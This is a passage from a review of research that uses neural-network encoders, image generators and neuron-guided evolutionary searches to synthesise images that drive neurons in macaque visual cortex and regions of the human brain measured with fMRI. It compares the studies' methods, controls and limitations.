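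The full study appeared in 2026. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), a Kempner Institute account by the study's eight researchers, describes sweeps across 11 firing rates that reached far beyond each neuron's normal range. Leading models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed in how well they controlled firing. Reznik and colleagues cite the study for the finding that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

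When targets are far beyond the normal range, the scores may understate the advantage of the encoders with the best control, because a neuron can't fire arbitrarily fast. Pictures that drive it to its limit produce a curve that flattens at the top, which lowers the correlation. Pictures that barely affect the neuron never reach the limit, so they avoid this penalty.

### Controlling one site and leaving its neighbours alone

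A control correlation doesn't measure how much the firing changes or whether the picture excites every neuron nearby. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, measured both. They used a robust ResNet-50 to alter photographs so that chosen sites in macaque IT would fire more while the other sites' firing stayed the same. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, usually with about ten sites each, and fitted the encoder to at least 10,000 photographs shown twice, more than twelve times as many as Prince and colleagues used.

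They describe the activity of $n$ sites as a point in $n$ dimensions. Changing the photograph moves the point by a vector $\Delta$, and the goal is to move it in a chosen direction $\hat u$, a vector of length one. The intended and unintended changes are

$$\text{DM} = \Delta\cdot\hat u, \qquad \text{DOM} = \frac{\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

DM stands for direction modulation and DOM for direction orthogonal modulation. The unit is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of responses to natural photographs after a transformation that removes correlations between sites. A site's weakest and strongest responses are about $4\sigma$ apart.

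In an experiment with seven sites, the group targeted three, one at a time, and raised their activity by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5$\sigma$. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 in response to the altered ones. These rates are sums over the several neurons that each electrode picked up. The other sites usually changed little.

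For more general goals, such as raising several sites together, the intended change was typically $2.7\sigma$, or 2.6 times the size of the unintended change. Dividing the unintended change by $\sqrt{n-1}$ raises this ratio. With ten sites, the division reduces the unintended change to a third of its full length, which was about $3.2\sigma$, slightly longer than the intended change. But the unintended change pointed in different directions for different photographs, so averaging over many photographs reduced its full length to about $1.6\sigma$, while the intended change stayed the same.

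The encoder predicted larger and more precise effects than the group measured, but it generally predicted which directions would be easier to achieve. Three of the four experiments tested the eight directions that the encoder ranked easiest and the two it ranked hardest. This weakens the evidence, because correctly predicting the difference between two extreme groups can produce a high correlation by itself. The fourth experiment is a better test because it drew its ten directions evenly from the whole ranking.

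Gaziv and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the overprediction: each monkey's visual system may have quirks that no single backbone can capture, the backbone may be wrong for all monkeys, or the regression may have assigned the wrong weights. They tested the third by replacing the monkey with units from the backbone itself, so that the encoder's features were correct by design. Even with as many training photographs as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was only a fifth of what the encoder predicted. Fitting errors alone can therefore cause a large shortfall, so overprediction in a real neuron doesn't prove that the backbone lacks the right features.

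The success of these pictures supports the encoder but reveals little about what the neurons prefer. The changes were nearly invisible to people and varied greatly with the photograph and the site. The encoder predicted that adding the same pattern to every photograph would have almost no net effect. Researchers can't see a face outline or a patch of fur in these changes, as they can in the more visible changes in the sweeps.

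This study also has no standard encoder for comparison. It shows that an encoder with a robust backbone can achieve strong and fairly selective control, but a standard backbone fitted to 10,000 photographs might have done as well. The group concentrated on raising activity because early tests suggested that lowering it was harder. A sweep in the parametric control test includes both raising and lowering activity, so a good overall correlation could hide poor control at the lower end.

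### Better features or smoother gradients

Adversarial training could improve control by giving the backbone features closer to those the neurons respond to, such as the outline of a face instead of its texture. It could also improve control while leaving the features much the same, by smoothing the gradients so that faint patterns no longer change the prediction sharply. The search would then have to make larger, more visible changes to the image.

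If smoother gradients alone explain why some encoders make better images, a standard encoder might correctly predict responses to any reasonable image and still be unable to generate a good one. Some encoders in the 2026 study fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues report that they could predict which of the other encoders' images would work. But under the regression account, the same pattern would appear if an encoder had wrong weights on features that rarely vary, even if its gradients were perfectly smooth.

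Two other results suggest that the features differ as well, because neither depends on a gradient through the networks being compared. In Ren and Bashivan's test, robust backbones better predicted responses to synthetic images that other encoders had produced years earlier. In the work by Muzellec and Kar that Mineault describes, the units of adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from neural activity.

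Robust networks still differ considerably from biological vision. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to find pictures that two robust classifiers confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures with four classifiers and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. None of the four classifiers did better than the rest, and each agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be half, because the two classifiers always disagreed and every answer had to match exactly one of them.

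Their test of 17 other robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. These classifiers agreed with people on 67.3 per cent of choices, whereas people agreed with each other on 81.3 per cent. The test compared labels rather than firing rates, and a network could categorise images differently from a person yet still contain features that suit IT neurons. But robust training alone does not guarantee that an encoder's optimised images are free of artefacts.

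A direct way to test whether the robust encoder's advantage comes from its features or its smoother gradients would be to select controversial photographs instead of synthesising controversial images. Researchers could run a standard and a robust encoder of the same neuron on millions of photographs and show the animal those on which the predictions differ most. Selecting photographs requires no gradients, so if the neuron's responses still followed the robust encoder's predictions, smoother gradients could not be the reason. The search that Reznik and colleagues used would also work, because it tries batches of candidate images and keeps the best without computing a gradient, although its generator limits the images it can find.

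Another approach would be to vary only the strength of adversarial training. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses networks trained at nine such strengths to build encoders of fMRI responses. If control of single neurons improved steadily with training strength, that would be stronger evidence that the benefit comes from robustness than a comparison of one robust network with one standard network. Ren and Bashivan's results suggest that control is more likely to peak at an intermediate strength, because their robust networks predicted V4 responses to synthetic images best at intermediate strength.

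## Searches guided by the neurons themselves

All the optimised images discussed so far came from encoders and could inherit the encoders' errors. Another design uses no encoder. An image generator makes a batch of pictures, the animal looks at them, and the neuron's measured firing gives each picture a score. A search algorithm then uses the scores to make the next batch. A model's errors can't inflate a picture's score, because the score is the neuron's actual response. But the generator still limits which pictures are possible, every score is noisy, and a session has time for only a few thousand pictures.

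### Breeding pictures from firing rates

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran such searches in macaque IT. Their generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a 256 × 256 pixel colour image. Its makers had trained it on more than a million photographs to reconstruct each photograph from the activity that photograph produced in a late layer of AlexNet.

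Each search began with 40 grey textures. The monkey saw each picture once, for a tenth of a second, and the score was the neuron's firing between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, minus its background rate. A genetic algorithm kept the ten best codes and bred 30 new ones. Each new code took three-quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from another, with random changes to about a quarter of them. The chance of code $i$ becoming a parent was

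$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/2}}$$

where $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded the average of its generation. A picture two standard deviations above average was therefore 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. The ten surviving pictures appeared again in the next generation, so one that had scored well by luck would probably not last. The group ran up to 250 generations in one to three hours.

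A search guided by neurons depends on the generator much more than an encoder search does. An encoder provides an exact gradient, but a neuron provides only a firing rate, so the algorithm has to try random changes and keep the ones that raise the rate. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a typical random step's length lies along the gradient. That is 0.2 per cent for the 196,608 pixel values of these pictures and 1.6 per cent for the 4,096 numbers of a generator code.

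### Evolved images in inferotemporal cortex

Ponce's group ran 46 searches in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of six monkeys, at sites where the electrode picked up either a single neuron or several. Firing in response to the synthetic pictures rose significantly in 45 of the searches, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures changed little, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

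For one neuron, searches on three different days each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Two days after one of these searches, researchers showed its pictures again, along with 2,550 natural images, 10 to 12 times each. The neuron still responded more strongly to pictures from later generations than to earlier ones, so chance variation in the scores could not fully explain the improvement during the search. The natural images that excited it most showed monkeys' faces and torsos.

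The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the evolved images produced the stronger response in 24 of these. However, the natural sets contained at most 2,550 images. When Cowley and colleagues searched 500,000 photographs for V4 neurons, the best ones produced responses almost as strong as those to optimised images. The site that preferred a natural image responded most to photographs of a masked and gowned animal-care worker whom the monkey saw every day. Its evolved images somewhat resembled that person.

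As a check, the group ran six searches in V1, where simple gratings can reveal a neuron's preferred orientation. The orientations in the evolved images correlated with those preferences at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 when the group shuffled the pairs.

A search can also fail because of noise or too few trials. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) measured these limits by running the method on units of artificial networks. With 10,000 presentations and no noise, the search raised the activation of a classifier's "goldfish" unit to 72, compared with 41 for the best of 1.4 million photographs. With noise typical of a neuron that fires about 20 spikes to a good picture, the search still beat random photographs in most layers, but not significantly in the final layer of one network, where units are most selective. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a selective neuron has no strong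 stimulus within the generator's range.

Searches from different starting points produced different images that activated a unit about equally strongly. In later layers, images halfway between two such results usually activated the unit less than either. This suggests that a unit's response may have several separate peaks, though it could also have one curved ridge of equally effective images.

### Separating the neuron's influence from the generator's

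*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 128 sites in two monkeys, using the same type of generator with a more efficient search algorithm. The group called the evolved images prototypes and compared them with reference images chosen to excite the site under test, which made the comparison demanding.

| Area | Searches (monkey A, B) | Last images beat the first | Last images beat the references |
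|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 29, 35 | 97%, 91% | 97%, 89% |
| V4 | 28, 30 | 86%, 93% | 79%, 67% |
| IT | 70, 60 | 71%, 83% | 61%, 55% |

Searches also took longer in IT, needing 16 to 18 generations to reach half of the final response, compared with 10 to 12 in V1/V2. Some searches in IT may therefore have failed because they ran out of time.

The prototypes looked different in each area. Those from V1/V2 often contained black and white contours, while those from IT suggested faces, bodies and fruit. To check these impressions, Rose and colleagues measured how strongly the prototypes activated AlexNet units with known preferences. Units for black and white stripes responded most to V1/V2 prototypes, and units for body parts responded most to IT prototypes. Units for faces also responded most to IT prototypes, but the difference fell just short of significance in both monkeys.

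The study's most useful check was to run the generator without a neuron. Rose and colleagues measured an image's complexity as the fraction of its wave-like components needed to rebuild it. This fraction rose from 0.03 in the first generation to 0.16 in the prototypes. When the group replaced the neuron's scores with the closeness of each code to a random target, complexity rose further, to about 0.20. The increase therefore came from the generator and the search rather than from the neurons favouring complexity, and the neurons kept complexity about a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been.

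A similar control tests the claim that prototypes resemble the parts of a scene monkeys look at. Prototypes scored 0.47 and 0.46 for similarity to the regions the two monkeys looked at first, on a scale where 1 is identical. Pictures made by scrambling the prototypes' codes scored 0.44. The difference was statistically reliable but small, so most of the resemblance didn't depend on the neurons.

### Two generators for the same neuron

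In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for each site, each with a different generator. DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 study, mostly makes textures without complete objects, while BigGAN makes realistic pictures of single objects. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), meaning that each was trained to make pictures that a second network, trained to tell generated pictures from photographs, would classify as photographs.

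DeePSim is the more flexible of the two generators. When Wang and Ponce tried to copy 101 photographs with each, the median pixel correlation between copy and original was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colour but put a human-like figure in the middle of the picture.

The group recorded from V1, V4 and posterior IT (PIT) in two monkeys, mostly at sites that picked up several neurons. They mixed the pictures from the two searches at random, so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording affected both searches. The goal of each search was to raise average firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The group counted a search as successful if two successive batches made the site fire significantly more than the first two had.

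| Area | Pairs of searches | Texture search succeeded | Object search succeeded | Stronger response at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Textures |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 | Textures |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 | No clear difference |

The object generator, BigGAN, probably failed in V1 because it could not alter its pictures in the ways that mattered for V1. A poor start was not the cause, since its first pictures drove the sites in every area harder than the first textures did. A researcher who had used only BigGAN would have ended up with a picture of an object for each V1 site and no sign that a texture could drive the site harder.

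In PIT, where both searches succeeded, the final responses were almost identical, at 0.821 of the session's maximum for textures and 0.820 for objects. The object search reached this level faster, in about 18 batches compared with 22 for the texture search. In artificial networks, however, texture searches drove units harder in every layer, even the object-classification layer. An encoder with such a network as its backbone might therefore underestimate how strongly PIT neurons respond to object-like pictures.

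In PIT, textures and objects produced equal responses on average, but the timing differed. Textures produced stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and objects did so from 110 milliseconds onwards. The preference a study found would therefore have depended on whether it counted only the early spikes or only the late ones. In V4, textures produced stronger responses until about 110 milliseconds, after which the two were similar.

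### What the two pictures have in common

If two very different pictures drive a PIT site equally well, neither can be called its preferred stimulus. A feature that appears in both is a better candidate. For one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass, with a similar curve along its neck. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to local features that can occur in many objects.

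The statistical evidence for shared features is real but modest. Similarity, measured using the features of an adversarially trained network, averaged 0.414 for two pictures from the same session and 0.397 for pictures from different sessions, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the scores are normally distributed, a random pair from the same session would be more similar than a random pair from different sessions only 56 per cent of the time. The measure may understate what the pictures share, because it covers much more of the picture than one small feature and because some of the different-session pairs came from the same site on different days. Showing the curve alone, cut out of the bird, would be a more direct test.

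Wang and Ponce also tested whether the object searches had reached a peak in firing. In 55 experiments with four monkeys, they gradually changed the final picture in 10 to 20 different directions, with nine versions along each. After successful searches, firing was highest for the final picture or one of its two nearest neighbours in 192 of the 342 directions that affected firing significantly (56 per cent, compared with a third expected by chance). After weak searches, the figure was 31 per cent. Successful searches had usually come close to a peak, but only among the pictures that BigGAN can make.

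### What a generator can hide

Encoder searches have the same problem when they use a generator. *NEvo* (2026), a paper on synthesising video for the brain, lists statistical limits on the image, GANs and diffusion models as the usual ways to constrain such searches. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps, and the encoder's gradient can steer each step towards a higher predicted response. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) uses this method to make images predicted to activate chosen brain regions.

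Limiting a search to natural-looking images can hide both an encoder's errors and a neuron's preference for something unnatural, as the example of shading and fine grain showed. A generator that couldn't make fine grain would have the same effect.

| Search space | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | Any picture is possible | Exploits errors in the encoder, and needs a gradient |
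| Texture GAN (DeePSim) | Flexible enough to copy many photographs | Rarely makes whole objects |
| Object GAN (BigGAN) | Makes realistic objects | Adds objects, and can miss simple patterns |
| Diffusion model | Makes varied, realistic pictures | Can make an unnatural preference look natural |

Some generator artefacts are easy to spot. Ponce and colleagues noticed that the same odd shape often appeared to the right of centre in their evolved images. It also appeared in some simulated searches with no neuron, so it came from the generator. A generator's tendency to add fur or faces would be harder to recognise as an artefact, because a neuron might well respond to those.

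Wang and Ponce recommend repeating the search with a different generator. If a feature appears with only one generator, it is suspect, and comparing the neuron's responses to the image with and without that feature would settle whether it matters. Appearing with both makes a feature more credible, but two generators can share a bias. DeePSim and BigGAN, for example, both learned from ImageNet, whose photographs centre on objects. When images are optimised for an encoder, changing the generator also leaves the encoder untested.

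Replacing the neuron with a model saves recording time but reintroduces encoder error. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to search for pictures that produce a chosen pattern in a person's EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. Live EEG is slow and expensive to collect, so many of the tests replace the person with a network that predicts EEG from images. The predictions of nine such networks correlated with real EEG at 0.28 to 0.34, against a lower estimate of 0.39 for the noise ceiling. Success in these tests means only that the network predicted the chosen pattern for a picture. Li and colleagues also ran experiments with volunteers, including one in which live EEG guided the search.

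### Evolved images and encoder images for the same neuron

Noise and a shortage of trials can distort an evolved image, while an encoder's image can reflect whatever the encoder has wrongly learned. If both images contain the same unusual feature, it is unlikely to be an artefact of the encoder, and if the searches also used different generators, it is unlikely to come from the generator. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the encoder might be wrong, the evolution might have stopped too early, or the neuron might respond equally well to both images. Showing both to the neuron in a new session separates the last case from the others.

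Ponce and colleagues made this comparison at two IT sites in one monkey. During four evolution experiments, they also recorded responses to natural images, then fitted encoders to those responses with AlexNet as the backbone. They optimised images for each encoder in three ways: by changing pixels freely, by changing pixels while shifting the image slightly at each step, and by searching the codes of the generator used in the evolution experiments. In a fifth session, they recorded from the sites while showing the monkey all these images, along with evolved and natural ones, 25 to 36 times each.

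The evolved images evoked significantly stronger responses at the sites than the encoder's images did, whether those were made by optimising pixels or by using the generator. The comparison within the generator is the most informative because both searches could reach the same images, so the generator's limits can't explain the difference. The encoder's errors are the most likely explanation, although the two searches also used different algorithms.

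The encoders overpredicted responses to their own images and underpredicted responses to the evolved ones. Any imperfect encoder would tend to do this, because its own search favours images whose responses it overpredicts, while evolution guided by the neurons favours images whose responses it underpredicts. The measured difference in firing is therefore better evidence against these encoders than the prediction errors are.

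Two sites and an ordinary AlexNet backbone are a narrow basis for judging encoders in general. Adversarially trained backbones have since given much better control of IT neurons. Repeating the comparison with one of them, the same generator and more sites would measure how far responses to encoder-optimised images still fall short of the strongest responses the generator's images can evoke.

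## Brain scans of people shown optimised images

Researchers mostly use fMRI to test optimised images in people, because only small groups of neurological patients have electrodes in their brains. fMRI covers the whole brain without surgery, but it is slow and measures large populations of neurons at once. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than recordings from mice and monkeys about what any one neuron responds to most strongly.

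### What changes with fMRI

Each voxel already pools many neurons, and most studies also average all the voxels in a region. The search maximises this average, so the image it finds may not be the best one for any single neuron. Suppose that each neuron is linear, with a weight vector of length one, and that the cosine between any two neurons' weight vectors is $c$. If the region contains many neurons, the best image of length one drives them, on average, to only $\sqrt{c}$ of their individual maximum, which is about a third when $c$ is 0.1. A feature that excites only a few of the neurons barely changes the average, so this kind of experiment will probably miss it.

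The signal is also slow, so the responses to successive pictures overlap and researchers need a statistical model to separate them. In two of the main experiments, a new picture appeared every three seconds, and the volunteers saw between 325 and 480 different pictures in a session.

A scanning session allows too few presentations for the kind of search that Ponce's group ran in monkeys, where a neuron's firing guided the choice of images over thousands of presentations. Researchers can adjust an experiment during a scan when there are few options to search. *The Automatic Neuroscientist* (2016) used an algorithm to choose combinations of pictures and sounds from a two-dimensional grid during the scan, and for all five volunteers it ended near the combination that the researchers expected to be best. An image generator may have thousands of dimensions, so researchers optimise the images beforehand,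 using an encoder.

The encoder is often trained on other people's scans, because new volunteers rarely spend long enough in the scanner to train one from scratch. A common solution is to average encoders trained on scans of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom saw up to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Most of these photographs differed from person to person, so the errors that noise causes in the weights should be nearly independent, and averaging eight encoders would reduce their variance to about an eighth. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that come from a shared backbone.

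Averaging also discards preferences that only some people have. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, compared six people's responses to the same images in areas that respond to faces, bodies and words. Any two people's responses correlated at only 0 to 0.35. One person's responses to two showings of the same image usually agreed more closely than two people's responses did, so noise does not explain all of the disagreement between people.

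### Stronger responses than to average images

Gu's group chose images for three regions: part of the fusiform face area (FFA1), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and part of the visual word form area (VWFA1). They used the averaged encoder, with AlexNet as its backbone, to rank 72,000 photographs. For each region, they took the 40 with the highest predicted responses and the 40 with predicted responses closest to average.

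Gu's group also made 40 maximal and 40 average synthetic images per region with a version of BigGAN, which Wang and Ponce also used. They first generated 100 pictures from each of BigGAN's 1,000 object categories to find the categories with the best predictions, then adjusted the generator's random input to improve the pictures.

Six new volunteers saw all 480 images. In all three target regions, the maximal images produced significantly stronger responses than the average ones, for both photographs and synthetic images. The encoder's predictions therefore held for new people and a different scanner. But this test is fairly easy, because an encoder that had learned only that FFA1 responds to faces could pass it by choosing faces.

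The difference between maximal and average images was larger in people whose responses the encoder predicted more accurately. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that better encoders give better control, which is plausible, but the two measurements overlap. They calculated accuracy from the same session, which consisted entirely of maximal and average images. Let $d$ be the difference between the average responses to the two sets, divided by the standard deviation within each. An encoder that gave one prediction to every maximal image and a lower one to every average image would correlate with the responses at

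$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

which is 0.24 when $d$ is 0.5 and 0.45 when $d$ is 1. A person who responded more strongly to the maximal images would thus raise the encoder's accuracy automatically. Noisy scans would also lower both numbers together. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of ordinary photographs would make the comparison fairer.

Optimised images can also change activity outside the visual system. The 2026 revision of *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in the amygdala, a structure better known for its role in emotion. The group started with 65 photographs whose predicted response was close to zero. They used a diffusion model to create versions of each photograph intended to raise or lower the prediction, and a second encoder to choose among them.

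The images meant to raise the response did so in six new volunteers, compared with the starting photographs. The images meant to lower it produced a lower average response, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). Most of the images meant to raise the response showed faces with strong expressions, while those meant to lower it mainly showed buildings and vehicles. Images from the same set appeared in blocks of 14, so part of the effect could come from alertness or emotion that built up during a run of expressive faces. Showing images from both sets in random order would remove that possibility.

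### The best photographs are hard to beat

Synthetic images had no clear advantage over well-chosen photographs in the regions they targeted. In Gu's experiment, responses to the maximal synthetic images and the maximal photographs did not differ significantly in FFA1 or EBA. The photographs produced stronger responses in VWFA1.

The generator, BigGAN, cannot produce legible text, which probably explains the result in the word area. The synthetic images for VWFA1 showed things that normally carry text, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the text was unreadable. The photographs included road signs with clear lettering. If the region prefers legible words, this search could not have found its best image.

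The amygdala experiment also showed no significant difference between Chen and colleagues' generated images and the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 (p = 0.870). The experiment could have missed a modest advantage, because with 65 images per set and a correction for ten comparisons, a true difference would have needed to be about 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. The large pool of photographs also made it harder for the generated images to do better, as it did in macaque V4.

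Synthetic images did produce stronger responses than photographs in two other regions in Gu's study, a face area near the front of the temporal lobe (aTLfaces) and part of the fusiform body area (FBA1). The images that produced the stronger responses in aTLfaces had been optimised for FFA1, and those that did so in FBA1 had been optimised for EBA. The photographs had also been chosen for FFA1 and EBA, and in aTLfaces and FBA1 they produced no stronger responses than average photographs did. Photographs chosen for aTLfaces and FBA1 might have reversed the result, so the experiment doesn't show that synthetic images can drive these regions harder than the best photographs can.

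The same six volunteers returned for a second session, in which the researchers tested images made for each individual. The researchers built each volunteer's encoder as a weighted sum of the eight existing FFA1 encoders plus a constant, and fitted the weights using 384 images from the first session. This method needs little data, but it can only represent preferences that are a mixture of the original eight people's. Each volunteer saw images optimised for their own FFA1, images optimised for the other volunteers and images from the group encoder.

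The table gives the estimated advantage of each person's own synthetic images in five face areas, ordered from the back of the brain to the front. Negative numbers mean the other images produced stronger responses.

| Face area | Over group synthetic images | Over other people's synthetic images | Over the person's own best photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area (OFA) | −0.016 (p = 0.898) | 0.019 (p = 0.898) | −0.020 (p = 0.898) |
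| FFA1, the target | −0.002 (p = 0.984) | 0.074 (p = 0.437) | −0.045 (p = 0.437) |
| FFA2 | 0.076 (p = 0.095) | 0.112 (p = 0.005) | −0.077 (p = 0.032) |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214 (p = 0.025) | 0.179 (p = 0.020) | −0.005 (p = 0.909) |
| aTLfaces | 0.122 (p = 0.058) | 0.134 (p = 0.025) | 0.103 (p = 0.025) |

Personalised synthetic images had no significant advantage in FFA1, the region they targeted. Their advantages appeared further forward, in regions that the personal encoders did not model. Personalised photographs had no such advantage in any region. Gu's group suggest that people differ more in these later regions, and that slightly odd synthetic faces may draw more attention there. Both are possible, but neither explains why images tuned to one person's FFA1 should suit that person's other face areas better than FFA1 itself.

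In aTLfaces, synthetic images did again produce stronger responses than photographs, but in the same six people and with the same kind of generator. The group also acknowledges that the results may not extend to other images made in the same way, because its statistical model did not treat the individual images as a random sample.

### Driving one region more than another

An image can drive a region strongly without being specific to it. Shinkle and Lescroart tried to avoid this by searching for differences between regions. They worked with five regions: V3, an early visual area; LO, which responds to objects; the face area FFA; the body area EBA; and RSC, which responds to scenes. They standardised each region's fitted weights, subtracted the average over all five regions, and optimised the image for what remained:

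$$\beta_{\text{contrast}} = z - \bar z$$

Here $z$ is the target region's standardised weights and $\bar z$ is the average. If all five regions respond to high contrast, the subtraction removes that shared preference, so the search is less likely to increase contrast.

The volunteers then saw the images in the scanner. In four of the five regions, images made for that region produced a stronger response than images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in EBA, FFA and RSC in one volunteer, and only in FFA in the other. Each test compared only 20 values, so only differences of nearly a standard deviation or more could reach significance.

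Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the average prediction for four people and showed them to four others. The target region again responded most to its own images for V3, EBA, FFA and RSC, but not for LO. The result for RSC was not significant, while those for V3, EBA and FFA were. These results support the claim that the images are region-specific, but the experiments included no photographs for comparison. Images optimised for the difference between the target's response and its neighbours' also need not produce the strongest possible response, because the search avoids features that would excite them all equally.

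A larger test involved BrainDiVE, the diffusion method introduced in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*. That paper checked that the generated images contained the expected categories and used behavioural data to support some finer divisions within regions, but it did not measure brain responses to the images. *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (Henderson, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured those responses in 12 new volunteers. Henderson presented the work at the Vision Sciences Society in May 2026.

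The optimised images produced strong responses concentrated in the regions they targeted, and these regions were significantly more category-selective than they were with natural images. Selectivity measures how much more a region responds to one category than to others, so it can increase even if the strongest response does not. Suppose a face area responds at 2.0 to photographs of faces and 1.0 to photographs of places. If it responds at 2.0 to generated faces and 0.6 to generated places, its selectivity has risen, although the generated faces activate it no more than the photographed ones. A generator can easily cause this by leaving out the passers-by who appear in many photographs of streets.

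Henderson and colleagues also made images that drove two face areas, OFA and FFA, to different degrees. This is stronger evidence of fine control than a difference between a face area and a place area, since an encoder that only selected for faces couldn't produce it.

Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (*In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, 2024) used a method they call relational neural control to select images by their predicted effects on pairs of visual regions. For each pair, they searched 73,000 photographs for images that encoders predicted would raise both responses, lower both, or raise one while lowering the other. Because the candidates were photographs, the encoders did not have to predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of image, on which they were less accurate. The encoders explained 78 per cent of the explainable variance in V1 and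 53 per cent in V4 on held-out photographs, but 61 and 39 per cent on synthetic images.

The photographs predicted to raise activity in V1 and lower it in V4 had finely detailed backgrounds, such as green vegetation. Those predicted to do the opposite showed objects on plain backgrounds, such as an aeroplane against the sky. When the group searched other collections of photographs, they still found fine detail and isolated objects, but not always vegetation and aeroplanes, so those particular subjects were probably incidental.

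Six new volunteers viewed the photographs chosen for V1 and V4. The four goals gave eight predictions, one for each area under each goal, and seven of them held. The photographs meant to raise V4's response and lower V1's did lower V1's, but they did not raise V4's significantly. This was the most direct test of the idea that object-like shapes drive V4 without the fine detail that drives V1. The V4 encoders were less accurate, which may be the reason. V4 also receives much of its input through V1, so it may be hard to raise V4's response with a picture that lowers V1's.

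The group also used an image generator to make simpler pictures for the same goals. The search first brought the predicted responses to a threshold, then reduced the size of the compressed image file while keeping the responses there, which removed anything the encoder did not need. For the goal of V4 over V1, this left small shapes on a plain background. The volunteers saw only the photographs, so the evidence for the simpler pictures comes from the encoders alone. V4 did not respond to the photographs as predicted, which is a reason for caution about the simpler pictures.

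Relational neural control can also target the pattern of activity across a region's voxels instead of the average. The researchers chose one batch of photographs that they expected V1 and V4 to group similarly, and another that they expected the two areas to group differently. Both predictions held in the new volunteers. Many photographs in the first batch had sky in the upper half. Blank sky reduces activity in the voxels that respond to the upper visual field, so in both V1 and V4, images with sky produce patterns similar to one another.

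The five experiments support different claims:

| Experiment | Stronger response than to average or neutral images | Stronger response than to the best photographs | Specific to the target region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Yes, in all three targets | No: two ties and one loss | Neighbouring areas for the same category often responded too |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, when raising the response | No significant difference | No: many other regions changed as well |
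| Shinkle and Lescroart | Not tested | Not tested | In four of five regions, not always significantly |
| Henderson and colleagues | Strong responses in the targets | Greater selectivity, which is a different measure | Yes, including between two face areas |
| Gifford and colleagues | Seven of eight predicted changes, using photographs | Not applicable | V1 rose while V4 fell, but V4 did not rise while V1 fell |

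In the amygdala experiment, the generator changed brain activity in ways unrelated to the target, which is why the last column needs its own measurements. Chen and colleagues found that their generated images produced stronger responses than photographs in V4 and two nearby areas, whether the aim was to raise or lower the amygdala's response. They suggest that the generator's bright colours and textures caused this. Photographs produced stronger responses in areas that process motion and bodies, perhaps because they showed more whole people doing things.

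### What a picture of a face adds

Researchers have known since the 1990s that the fusiform face area responds to faces. If an image optimised for this area shows a face and the area responds, that confirms the method works but adds little to what they knew about the area. The experiment doesn't show which features of the face mattered, such as its eyes, outline, expression or skin texture. In the monkey recordings, two encoders of face-responsive neurons differed on this kind of detail.

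A generator can make a brain region's preference for a category look purer than it is. Chen's group used a separate image-recognition network to sort the top 100 images for each of four regions into faces, bodies, scenes or text. The table gives the percentage of images that fell into each region's expected category, averaged over the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

| Top 100 images | Face area | Body area | Place area | Word area |
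|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest measured response | 45.5 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 34.6 |
| Photographs with the highest predicted response | 60.0 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 50.0 |
| Generated images with the highest predicted response | 84.8 | 70.9 | 97.9 | 76.8 |

Noise in the measured responses explains some of the difference between the first two rows. It can't explain the rise from 60.0 to 84.8 per cent in the face area, since the same encoder ranked both sets. The search may have found something that photographs rarely contain, such as a face filling the whole picture. Alternatively, the region may respond to a simpler feature, which the diffusion model turned into a face.

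Some of the images suggest preferences that researchers did not already know about. Shinkle and Lescroart's encoder produced scene-like images for a patch of the parietal lobe where another group had recently reported a scene-selective area. It also produced body-like images for voxels just behind the main place area, where nobody had described a preference for bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart have not yet tested that prediction in the scanner.

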